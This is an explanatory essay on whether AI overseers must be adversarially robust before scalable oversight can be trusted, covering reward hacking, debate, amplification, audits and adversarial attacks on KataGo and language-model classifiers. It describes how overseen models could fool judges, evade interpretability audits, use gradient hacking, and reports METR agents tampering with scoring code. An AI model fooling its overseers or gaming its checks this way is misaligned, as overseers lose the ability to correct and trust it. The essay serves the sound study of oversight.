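# Whether adversarial robustness must be solved before scalable oversight can rely on AI systems

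## Overseers, attackers and the claims in dispute

Scalable oversight means supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to train AI systems well with limited human attention. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused instead on the limits of human ability, since they had in mind systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites both definitions and finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that simpler arrangements, in which one AI system grades another's work, are already common in training.

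Machine-learning systems can fail badly on inputs chosen to make them fail. If training rewards a model for satisfying an AI judge, the model may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the work. Some researchers infer that judges must become much harder to fool before anyone relies on them. Others look for oversight methods that work even with a fallible judge. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack and how much robustness is enough.

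### How one AI system comes to judge another

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method of training on human ratings, as applied to InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of the language model GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. The contractors also ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a second model that predicts as a single number how people would rate an output. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings more often. This last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, so the reward model alone scored the outputs. People preferred the outputs of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those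 of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Learning by trial and error takes far more attempts than people could rate. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a separate reward model spares the user from giving feedback on every attempt. This advantage is called sample efficiency, which means needing less human feedback to reach a given quality.

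The saving has a price, because training will make any output that the reward model overrates more common. How much this matters depends on the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes the model towards high scores. Developers often restrain it with a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of its starting model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) the penalised reward for an output y to a prompt x comes to

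r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, and π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model, respectively, assign to the output. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two models. β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a large β keeps the trained model close to it even when moving further would raise the score.

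An overseer is any AI system whose verdicts train or check another model, called the overseen model. It can be a reward model, a language model instructed to act as a judge, or a monitor that watches a system at work. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, calls the overseer the "helper" and the overseen model the "main system" in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

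### Work that people cannot mark

Human ratings are useful only when raters can tell good work from bad. Leike and colleagues list things that unaided people often cannot judge: machine code, a folded protein, the internal activations of a neural network, and a new gene whose effects on an ecosystem appear late. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) adds economic policy and the security of large computer networks. Economic growth over several years might show whether a policy worked, but a model cannot learn much from feedback that arrives once every few years. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that agents may also act faster than anyone can review their work.

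Raters' own habits of mind can also lead to errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people a language model's answers and let them research them online. Participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

Three proposals from 2018 try to stretch human judgement over such work.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate, in which two AI systems argue for their answers and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Because human time is expensive, a model that predicts the human verdict would judge most debates.

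Recursive reward modelling, from Leike and colleagues, trains agents to help people evaluate other agents. For example, an assistant that summarises the plot and checks the grammar helps a person rate the work of an agent learning to write novels. Each agent can then help evaluate the next, harder task, and the person does a shrinking share of the evaluation.

In amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the current model and combines their answers. The model learns to predict the combined answers, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

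At scale, all three put a learned model somewhere between the person and the verdict, so a careful person does not help much if that model lets bad work through.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps its accuracy on inputs chosen to make it err. Much of the research concerns inputs, typically images, that an attacker may change only slightly. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) urge researchers to look beyond such small changes. They observe that malware doesn't need to resemble any harmless program, so long as it gets past the detector. An AI overseer is in the same position as the detector. Exploiting it means producing outputs that it rates highly although they are bad by the standard it should apply, and those outputs don't have to look normal.

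Average figures hide this weakness. Suppose a judge never rejects a right answer and has a false-positive rate (the share of bad outputs that an overseer accepts) of 1%. On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it scores 99.5%, which most people would call excellent. Now suppose a model that has only wrong answers to some question offers the judge 100 of them. If the judge's errors are independent, it rejects all of them with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it accepts at least one with probability of about 63%.

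Over many such questions, the judge's average-case accuracy is still 99% per answer, but every answer it accepts is wrong. Its worst-case accuracy, which counts a question as a success only if the judge rejects all 100 answers, is 37%.

With a false-positive rate of 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 459 give a 99% chance. With a rate of one in 10,000, a hundred attempts succeed only about 1% of the time, but 10,000 attempts raise the chance to 63%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent, and the true chance could be lower or higher. If the hundred answers given to the first judge are near copies of one another, it will probably treat them alike, and the chance falls from 63% towards 1%. If the model learns something from each rejection, the chance is likely to be higher than 63%.

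### Who or what does the attacking

An outside attacker is a person who crafts inputs to cause an error, like the person who wrote the malware. They can take their time preparing, try inputs that the overseen model would never write, and stop at the first success.

A training process has no aims and reinforces whatever outputs score well, including bad ones. FAR.AI remarks that the adversary may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process". Such an adversary is persistent but limited, since it can only reinforce what the model already happens to produce. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this limit in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with other language models as judges, and could predict which flaw training would exploit first by multiplying how often the starting model produced the flaw by the judge's false-positive rate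 on it. As an invented example, a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears once in 1,000 answers produces 0.9 false rewards per 1,000 answers. A flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time but that appears once in 50 answers produces six, so training should exploit it sooner.

The same experiment shows how much a training process may miss. Before the researchers intervened, the model produced one of their 14 known kinds of flaw just 19 times in 174,760 answers, and control runs from a model without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 training steps. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws to study what happened next. An outside attacker with a list of the judge's weak points would have needed no such help. (The model was small and the runs short, so this is no promise about larger ones.)

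A deliberately deceptive model chooses outputs to mislead its overseer, and it might do so even where there is no reward to gain. FAR.AI considers a model that knows it will face tests and has long-term objectives of its own. Such a model would have reason to fool even a single final check that plays no part in its training. The distinction between deliberate deception and the effects of blind training is not sharp, though. Hendrycks and colleagues recall an experiment in which selection led digital organisms, very simple evolving programs with no intentions, to detect when they were under observation and "play dead" until it ended.

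Results on one kind of attacker are therefore only a partial guide to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained on inputs crafted to fool them (adversarial training) also seemed harder to exploit during reinforcement learning. The overseen models drifted less from their starting point, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. This is encouraging, but the judge's preference is slightly circular evidence because the judge is itself an overseer of the kind in question.

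### What the attacker can see

Suppose first that the attacker sees only the verdict on each piece of work it submits. Its chances of success then depend on how many submissions it makes. Ordinary reinforcement learning roughly fits this case, but the number of submissions is large. Each run by Lyu and colleagues scored 256 answers per step for 300 steps, or 76,800 in all. If all of them were wrong and the judge accepted 1%, it would give about 768 false rewards.

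An attacker who can query the judge freely can test answers in private and submit only one that passes. Unless someone logs the queries, overseers see a plausible answer and no record of the failed attempts. Limiting access helps, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it may be possible in practice to defend an unreleased system against attackers who have few or no queries.

An attacker with the judge's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, has little need to guess, because it can calculate which changes to an output would raise the score and make them. The false-positive rate is then a poor guide to the danger, because it describes answers produced without those calculations. Even if the judge wrongly approves only one answer in a million, the attack succeeds if the calculations lead to that answer.

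Keeping the judge secret is only a partial defence, because inputs that fool one model often fool another, so an attacker can practise on a substitute. This kind of shared error, a mistake that several overseers make on the same input, also makes it less likely that a panel of judges will catch what one judge misses.

### How good is good enough

People who call robustness "solved" or "unsolved" may have different standards in mind. The strictest standard requires that no exploitable input exist. A program can meet this standard at noughts and crosses, because exhaustive search finds perfect play. Humans fall short of it. FAR.AI gives the example of cult members who have lost their possessions, liberty and sometimes their lives through manipulation.

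FAR.AI sets a much lower standard: nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. By this standard, an AI system could keep giving a trickster 10% more than it should in a trade indefinitely, provided the loss stays bounded. FAR.AI also imagines a reward model for a driverless car that gives 1 point for arriving, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs, and minus 10 for a crash. Vandals could use the stickers to waste passengers' time, but a crash would still score lowest. The standard therefore depends on the difference between low-stakes settings, where no single error does lasting harm and people can correct errors later, and high-stakes settings, where one error can be irreversible.

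It is harder to apply to an overseer than to a car, because any harm from a reward model's mistakes comes later, through the model it trains. Many trivial misjudgements may or may not add up to something serious.

A third standard is accuracy on the outputs that the overseen model actually produces, even if the overseer would accept nonsense from other sources. This standard is attractive because people can measure it, but training changes the outputs. Lyu and colleagues tested six judges on the starting model's own answers and found balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on right and on wrong answers, between 93% and 99%. Training on hard problems, with flaws planted, still led to exploitation in 12 of 21 runs. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one. The standard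 is therefore useful only if the overseer stays accurate throughout training, and high accuracy at the start is weak evidence that it will.

### Three claims

The debate about robustness and oversight runs together three claims:

1. Oversight needs robust overseers. If the overseen model can exploit its overseer, the overseer's verdicts cannot make it safe.
2. Robustness must come before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the industrial revolution.
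3. Fault-tolerant design can take the place of robustness. Fault-tolerant oversight is oversight designed to give acceptable results even when an attacker fools some of its components.

One can accept some of these claims without accepting the others. FAR.AI expects many current proposals to fail because their overseers can be exploited, yet it puts more hope in fault tolerance than in making each component robust. These views are consistent because a fault-tolerant arrangement must withstand attack as a whole but doesn't need each part to do so.

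The claim about timing, that robustness is urgent, needs the most support. Someone can accept that oversight depends on robust overseers but deny the urgency, for instance because they expect people to be able to check AI systems' work themselves until quite late in AI development. The case for urgency also assumes that developers will rely on AI overseers when they build transformative AI, and that no fault-tolerant design can substitute for robustness.

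Whether oversight needs robust overseers depends partly on what "robust" means. If it means that no exploitable input exists, the claim is hard to believe, since human supervisors don't meet that standard and are still useful. If it means accuracy on the outputs the overseen model actually produces, the claim is close to a truism. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to seek adversarial robustness in learned reward functions and to test them regularly for loopholes. Leike and colleagues consider the exploitation of reward models possibly the greatest weakness of their own approach, but they think complete trust is both impossible and unnecessary. They would settle for justified confidence that each new system is more aligned with its users' intentions than the systems already in use.

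## The argument that vulnerable overseers will be exploited

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI made the case for robust overseers in March 2023, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. Most plans for making an advanced AI system safe, they observe, rely on some other AI system to train it or check it. If the main system can exploit its helper, the plan fails. They don't number their premises, but where an overseer's score trains another model, the argument comes to this:

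1. Training pushes the overseen model to raise the overseer's score.
2. The overseer rates some bad outputs highly.
3. Training finds such outputs before people correct the overseer.
4. What the model learns this way leaves it unsafe.

So oversight fails unless overseers are robust.

Premise 1 does little more than describe reinforcement learning, but it explains why the relationship between the two systems is adversarial even if nobody wants it to be. A bad answer that fools the overseer gets the same reward as a good one.

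Most of the evidence for premise 2 comes from attacks on existing systems. Gleave and colleagues guess that an adversary with moderate resources could exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task.

Premise 3 depends on whether the model finds the overseer's flaws faster than people can correct them. The overseer has a chance to improve if people keep rating new outputs during training and it learns from those ratings, but Gleave and colleagues see a significant risk that the corrections will come too slowly. The model may also learn to trick the people, in which case the overseer would learn from mistaken ratings.

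The authors argue least for premise 4. Their main worry is that a fooled overseer will train a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. They don't expect the overseer to cause a catastrophe directly. But some flaws in an overseer seem unlikely to cause misalignment. An overseer that overrates gibberish will produce a model that writes gibberish, which is useless but hardly dangerous, and critics of the argument doubt premise 4 for roughly this reason. The premise is more plausible if the flaw leads the overseer to reward something like hiding mistakes, since a model could carry that habit into other work.

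Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion requires an unstated fifth, that no system can be designed to tolerate a fooled overseer. Oversight may succeed with an overseer that is far from robust if a second check catches what the overseer missed, or if developers can undo the damage. Gleave and colleagues cannot believe the fifth premise themselves, given their hopes for fault tolerance, and they put the chance of solving robustness before transformative AI at only 20%. Their argument is therefore best read as an objection to plans that make no provision for a fooled overseer.

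### Ability and incentive

The numbered argument applies to reinforcement learning against an overseer's score. Some safety plans use AI helpers in other ways, and Gleave and colleagues compare these plans by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper.

A model's ability to exploit the helper depends on its computing resources as well as on how much of the helper it can observe. A model that must produce its exploit in a single pass through its own network can use far less computation than one that controls a large computing cluster.

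The incentive to exploit an AI overseer is strongest when the overseer's verdict is the training signal and weakest when the training goal has little to do with that verdict. A model may also have an incentive of its own if it has situational awareness, meaning it knows it is an AI system and can work out when it is being trained or tested.

The authors rate five approaches:

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
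|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (debate, recursive reward modelling) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative amplification | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

They call the ratings subjective and did not use any measurement or formula to set them. A "high" risk might mean 60% or 95%. The reasons in the table are more useful than the ratings, because a reader who rejects a reason can see which rating to change.

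A model trained against a learned reward model has a high incentive to exploit it, because doing so is part of what training rewards. Its ability to exploit it is presumably only medium because, although it gets many scored attempts, it doesn't have access to the reward model's weights.

Scalable oversight methods such as debate and recursive reward modelling get the same ratings because an AI system still supplies the training signal. These methods are meant to stop a model from tricking people, but according to Gleave and colleagues, they cannot protect against a situation that fools both the person and the AI system assisting that person. This is true, but it seems a weak reason for giving the two rows identical ratings. In debate, an opponent gains by exposing a trick, whereas an ordinary reward model has no opponent to help it. Someone who expects opponents to succeed would rate the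 debater's ability to exploit the judge as low.

In **imitation learning**, the model learns to match a set of examples, such as answers that people wrote, so training does not reward it for getting a better verdict from an overseer. The nearest thing to exploitation is overfitting, in which the model copies accidental features of the examples, and the paper treats this as fairly benign. The model might still develop aims of its own and hide them from other systems. Imitation is the safest training method in the table, but it reaches only roughly human performance, so it helps least with work that people cannot do or judge.

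**Imitative amplification.** In this version of amplification, each new model learns purely by imitation. The helper is the starting model, which the authors presume to be safe, and the main system is what amplification makes of it. When a copy splits up a question, it wants correct answers back, so it has a reason to avoid sub-questions that would trip up the other copies. That explains the low incentive. Ability is high because the copies share their weaknesses, and a model may know its own weaknesses better than any other system of similar capability does. (This knowledge could also help it defend itself, since recognising an exploit may be easier than inventing one, as the authors note.)

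**Auditing tools.** Some of these tools search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Others, called transparency or interpretability tools, examine a model's internal workings to find out how it produces its outputs. They rate well on ability because a model usually knows little about the tests ahead and cannot practise on them. The medium rating for incentive is an average over very different cases, from models with no long-term aims to deceptive ones that expect the test. The authors also point out that these tools do not make a model safe and can only help keep an unsafe one out of use.

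### One audit after training

Suppose a developer trains a model, runs an interpretability tool on it once and releases it only if the tool finds nothing wrong. The tool's results have not influenced training, so premise 1 is false here and the numbered argument does not apply.

A deceptive model could still try to pass, but it would have to expect the check, guess how the tool works and succeed at the first attempt. It would also have to hide something in its own weights, which it does not control directly. Gleave and colleagues mention one indirect route, gradient hacking, in which a model steers the changes to its weights by how it behaves during training. This is easier if the model influences the data it learns from, as is common in reinforcement learning.

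Attacking an AI system without having trained against it is hard but possible. In the board game Go, an attack trained against one program won about 3% of its games when used unaltered against two others, which the researchers say is better than human professionals manage. That rate would be too high for an overseer if a single missed deception could do irreversible harm.

How reassuring this case should be depends mostly on how likely the model is to be deceptive to begin with. The low ability rating looks right, but it seems less plausible that the developer will stop after one audit.

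### An audit that decides whether to retrain

Because a model that fails its audit may have been expensive to train, Gleave and colleagues expect developers to adjust the training process and try again instead of abandoning the model. This gives the training process several chances to produce a model that exploits the auditing tool. They compare this to a Go player on their team who adapted the attack by hand and, after only a few games, was often beating one of the programs that had mostly withstood the original attack.

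They also compare it to a familiar problem in machine learning, in which researchers use the same test to choose between models so many times that the model they pick does well on that test and little else.

Whether repeated use ruins an audit depends on how the developer uses the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, where a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but a slight change to the weights of a misaligned model that fails can make it pass.

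If the developer adds the test to the training objective, misaligned models learn to pass it. A model that passes then has only about a 10% chance of being aligned, so the test is nearly worthless. The test is quite useful if the developer instead keeps it out of training, discards each model that fails and trains a new one using another idea. Of every 100 models trained this way, about 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

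The result is sensitive to the numbers. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass twice as often as misaligned ones, the post's calculation gives a passing model about a 2% chance of being aligned.

It also assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, calls this very unrealistic, because the same people tend to devise all the attempts and may change only a few settings between them. In an extreme case that keeps the original numbers, either every idea on the list works (with a probability of 10%) or none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If one model fails before the next passes, the chance drops to 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. The chance drops because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, not because any model has learned about the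 test.

According to the reply, developers also need not always keep a good test out of training. Training on the test may make it less informative but also produce more aligned models. If training made every model pass but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than if it had held the test back. Developers therefore have to weigh the damage to the test against any improvement in the models, and the invented case assumes no improvement.

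Some developers plan to use audits in this repeated way. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model at several points in training, looking for the cause of any warning sign, then rewinding and training again. The company had already done something like this on a small scale when tests on partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 found signs of cheating on programming tasks, and adjustments to training partly fixed the problem. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges that each round selects slightly for models that evade the audits. Anthropic thinks developers could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening the audits much if they had excellent versions of every audit the proposal lists. With only two or three kinds of audit and bad luck, a handful of rounds might be too many. According to the proposal, any estimate depends on how likely one thought misalignment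 was beforehand.

Robustness also matters for audits. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* says that researchers can use a detector of misalignment to test remedies, and that a more robust detector is more useful for this. A fragile detector may be good enough to check a finished model once, but not to guide many rounds of repair.

The risk is highest when developers train directly on a tool's findings. Gleave and colleagues cite an experiment by Papernot and colleagues (2017) on networks trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. These networks looked robust because the usual attack methods failed against them, but attacks developed on a different network still worked. The training had made the weakness harder for the usual methods to find, without removing it. By analogy, a model trained to look harmless to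 an interpretability tool might learn to keep what drives its behaviour where the tool doesn't detect it.

### One bad answer in a tree of questions

Amplification fails in a different way. Copies of the model can split their sub-questions again, forming a tree. If one sub-question causes a copy to answer badly, the copy above may build on that answer, and the error can spread to the rest of the tree, even though no copy has an incentive to mislead another.

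Suppose a question is split into ten, and the splitting is repeated for three levels, making 1,111 questions including the original. If each copy gives a badly wrong answer to one question in 1,000 and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such answer in the tree is about 67%. Many of these errors will be harmless, because the copy above has nine other answers to compare or because the point was minor. Asking several copies the same question and taking the majority answer also reduces chance errors.

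Using more copies of a model does not help much if the input itself causes the error. An argument that fools one copy will probably fool ten, because they are the same model. Amplification therefore needs a way to combine copies so that the group is harder to fool than any one of them, a problem known as security amplification. The usual hope is to split the input so finely that no copy sees enough of it to be misled, but an argument can mislead as a whole even when each step looks fine. *Prize for probable problems*, which lists the results of a contest for criticisms of an alignment approach, records a $3,000 award for a comment on why security amplification is likely to be harder than it seems.

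The medium rating for amplification thus depends on the starting model being safe and on no dangerous inputs coming from outside. The copies' low incentive to exploit each other is a reason to trust the questions they exchange, but it does not protect them if the original question is adversarial.

### What the authors concede

Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that much of this was already known. Researchers had long discussed reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Hendrycks and colleagues made the central point in 2021, though about a learned objective rather than an overseer. They wrote that if one neural network defines what counts as good and another must maximise it, the second has an incentive to find and exploit errors in the first. They therefore wanted learned reward functions to withstand optimisers. One of their examples is a program that learned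 to get a high score in a boat-racing game by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They also proposed monitoring, so they did not rely on robust objectives alone.

Gleave and colleagues claim to add a common framework for problems that looked separate. They expect that a solution to reward hacking could be adapted to solve many other robustness problems. They infer that reward hacking must also be extremely hard, since many researchers have tried and failed to solve those other problems. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an overseer that stays accurate only on what one model produces during one training run might be enough to prevent reward hacking in that run, yet be of little use for defending a malware detector against unknown attackers.

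Their other large concession is that most adversarial examples look like incompetence. The fooled system has misunderstood something basic about the world, and a system that confused is unlikely to threaten humanity. They accept this as a reason to expect transformative AI to arrive later, but reply that the danger comes from the system doing the fooling, which may be perfectly competent.

There is some evidence of competent exploitation. *Misalignment classifiers* discusses cases, collected by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which agents tampered with the code that scored their work instead of improving the work. The agents could report afterwards that this went against the specification, so they had not misunderstood the task. The scoring code was a simple program with no understanding of what it scored, and its weakness is not evidence of how capable the agents were.

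## Whether more capable models are harder to fool

The argument may apply only to today's overseers. If an AI judge overrates bad work because it misunderstands something, a judge that understands more should make that mistake less often. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* says that safety researchers have often assumed robustness would come with capability. It calls the idea plausible but deeply uncertain. Some evidence supports the idea, since image classifiers become harder to fool if they are first trained on a large, general dataset.

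This idea is difficult to test on systems that are worse than people at their task. Researchers had already trained opponents to defeat simulated robots by exploiting their weaknesses, but the robots performed below human level and may have lost simply because they weren't very good. A better test needs a system that outperforms every person.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions.

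If greater capability makes any AI system robust, one would expect it to do so in Go, where several features should make attacks difficult. A Go program's whole purpose is to withstand opponents, which is only one aim among many for most AI systems. The attacker can only place stones or pass. Search should catch some of the network's mistakes, and an idealised version of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

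The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but had no access to the network's weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers blocked this strategy with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

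They repeated the attack against the patched program, and the new adversary found a more serious weakness. Training it took just under 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still won 82% of games when KataGo searched a million positions per move. Raising the search to 10 million positions, about 2,400 times the original number, lowered the adversary's win rate to 72%, only about a quarter below where it started. A search that large takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 82% and 72% figures are rough because they come from 50 games each.

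The adversary won with a simple strategy. KataGo built a large ring of connected stones, the adversary gradually surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not defend it in time. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

The adversary loses at Go to human amateurs, so it cannot be winning through general skill. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player on the research team, learned its strategy from records of its games. Without help from a computer, he then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that a system can surpass top professionals in ordinary play and still do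 worse than an amateur in certain situations.

This result refutes the simplest version of the hope, that sufficiently high capability guarantees robustness. It doesn't show how common such blind spots are, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the part of KataGo that failed, the network's estimate of who is winning, is somewhat like an overseer because it is a learned score, like a reward model's. The adversary won by reaching positions that the network overrated, and KataGo's high confidence gave no warning of the error.

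### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions that contained the ring pattern as the starting point for 0.08% of its training games, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The existing adversary won none of its 50 games against a version from May 2023, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same version searching 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

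Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, with these results:

| Defence | Positions the defender searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (version of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
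| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary in the first row found a new weakness that did not involve a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training the program it beat.

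The nine rounds were meant to exhaust the possible attacks. In each round, the defender trained against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved defender. The defender quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time but remained vulnerable to the next. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81% of games against the defender, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

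There was progress, though. That separate adversary won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, and further training didn't help it. The 42% in the table came from a different adversary, the last from the nine rounds, which had used 26% as much compute as the defender.

The final defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might be bad at judging a ring that stretches across the board. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network without this emphasis on neighbourhoods. The program reached professional strength but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never come across the positions that would expose its error.

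Whether these results favour attack or defence depends on the measure. Over the nine rounds, the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences, so fixing a known weakness takes relatively little compute. But each fix covers little. A defender that had learned to handle one kind of ring often failed against another, even though the rings look similar to people, who find them equally easy to deal with. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers could find attacks with less compute. Developers who patch an AI judge each time they discover a trick may well have the same problem, because they cannot tell from the patch alone whether the judge can now resist similar tricks.

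### Does size help language models?

Go programs do only one thing, and more general systems might be harder to fool. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns.

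They turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks. Two were easy reading tasks, recognising spam and telling whether a film review was positive. Two involved comparing parts of the input, such as checking whether two passwords matched. The other two used people's judgements about which answers were more helpful or more harmless, the kind of data developers use to train reward models. A seventh task tested whether a model that writes text would refuse harmful requests.

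The attacks added a short string of text to an input. On the classification tasks, an attack succeeded if it turned a correct classification into a wrong one, so the researchers didn't count mistakes a model would have made anyway.

Among models not trained to resist attacks, larger ones were sometimes more robust and sometimes not. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against a model with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about 50 times smaller. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

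Adversarial training helped much more reliably. On several tasks, five rounds of it reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more compute in total, because they use more on each example.

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues worked out how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after the defender has spent a given amount on adversarial training. On a chart with logarithmic scales, the trend for each model size is roughly a straight line, which corresponds to

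A = c · D^s

Here D is the defender's compute, A is the attacker's, s is the slope of the line and c is a constant for each model size. If the slope is 1, a defender who doubles their compute forces the attacker to double theirs. If it is below 1, the attacker needs less than double to keep up. For example, with a hypothetical slope of 0.5, a defender who uses 100 times as much compute forces the attacker to use only 10 times as much.

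The slope was below 1 at every model size studied, so attackers gain if both sides keep doubling their compute on the same model. An attack may still take more compute than the defence, because the total also depends on c. The lines for larger models were higher, so attackers needed more compute against the same amount of defence. If this continues, defenders who keep moving to larger models could eventually have the advantage.

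The long-run prediction extrapolates from models that are tiny by the standards of 2026. The largest adversarially trained model had 11.6 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as GPT-3, from 2020. The classifiers also did worst on the tasks most like an overseer's, which were judging helpfulness and harmlessness. On these tasks, the smallest and largest classifiers scored between about 59% and 71% even before any attack, when guessing would score 50%. A pattern found in such inaccurate classifiers may not hold for accurate ones.

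Compute is also an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to attack. Attacking a larger model takes more compute partly because each query uses more. This might deter an outside attacker, but when a developer trains one model against another, the developer supplies the compute for the queries. The number of attempts is therefore a better measure for overseers, and the results by that measure are less encouraging. Among classifiers without adversarial training, larger models in one family took more attempts to fool, while in the other family the number was similar across model sizes.

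Howe and colleagues also checked whether adversarial training protects against attacks the defender has not seen. They moved the added text from the end of the input to shortly before the end, and the larger models kept most of their robustness. When the researchers moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably robust. This is some evidence that larger models generalise better from the attacks they have seen, something the Go programs did badly, but the improvement was limited.

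### The price of robustness

Capability might even conflict with robustness. Suppose a judge marks essays, and a long list of references is usually a sign of careful work in ordinary essays. A judge that considers the references will be more accurate on average. But a model in training can add references without improving its essays, so a judge that ignores them is harder to fool but slightly less accurate on ordinary essays.

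*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a theoretical result by Tsipras and colleagues (2019) that shows such a trade-off in a simplified setting. It also gives figures for DensePure, a method from 2022 that guarantees an image classifier's answer against small changes to the picture:

- On unaltered photographs, DensePure was right 84% of the time. Ordinary classifiers had reached this level four years earlier, and the best of them now scored 91%.
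- For very small changes, DensePure could guarantee a correct answer on 77.8% of photographs.
- For changes three times as large, which people still cannot see, this fell to 54.6%. A classifier from 2012 had managed 62% on unaltered photographs.

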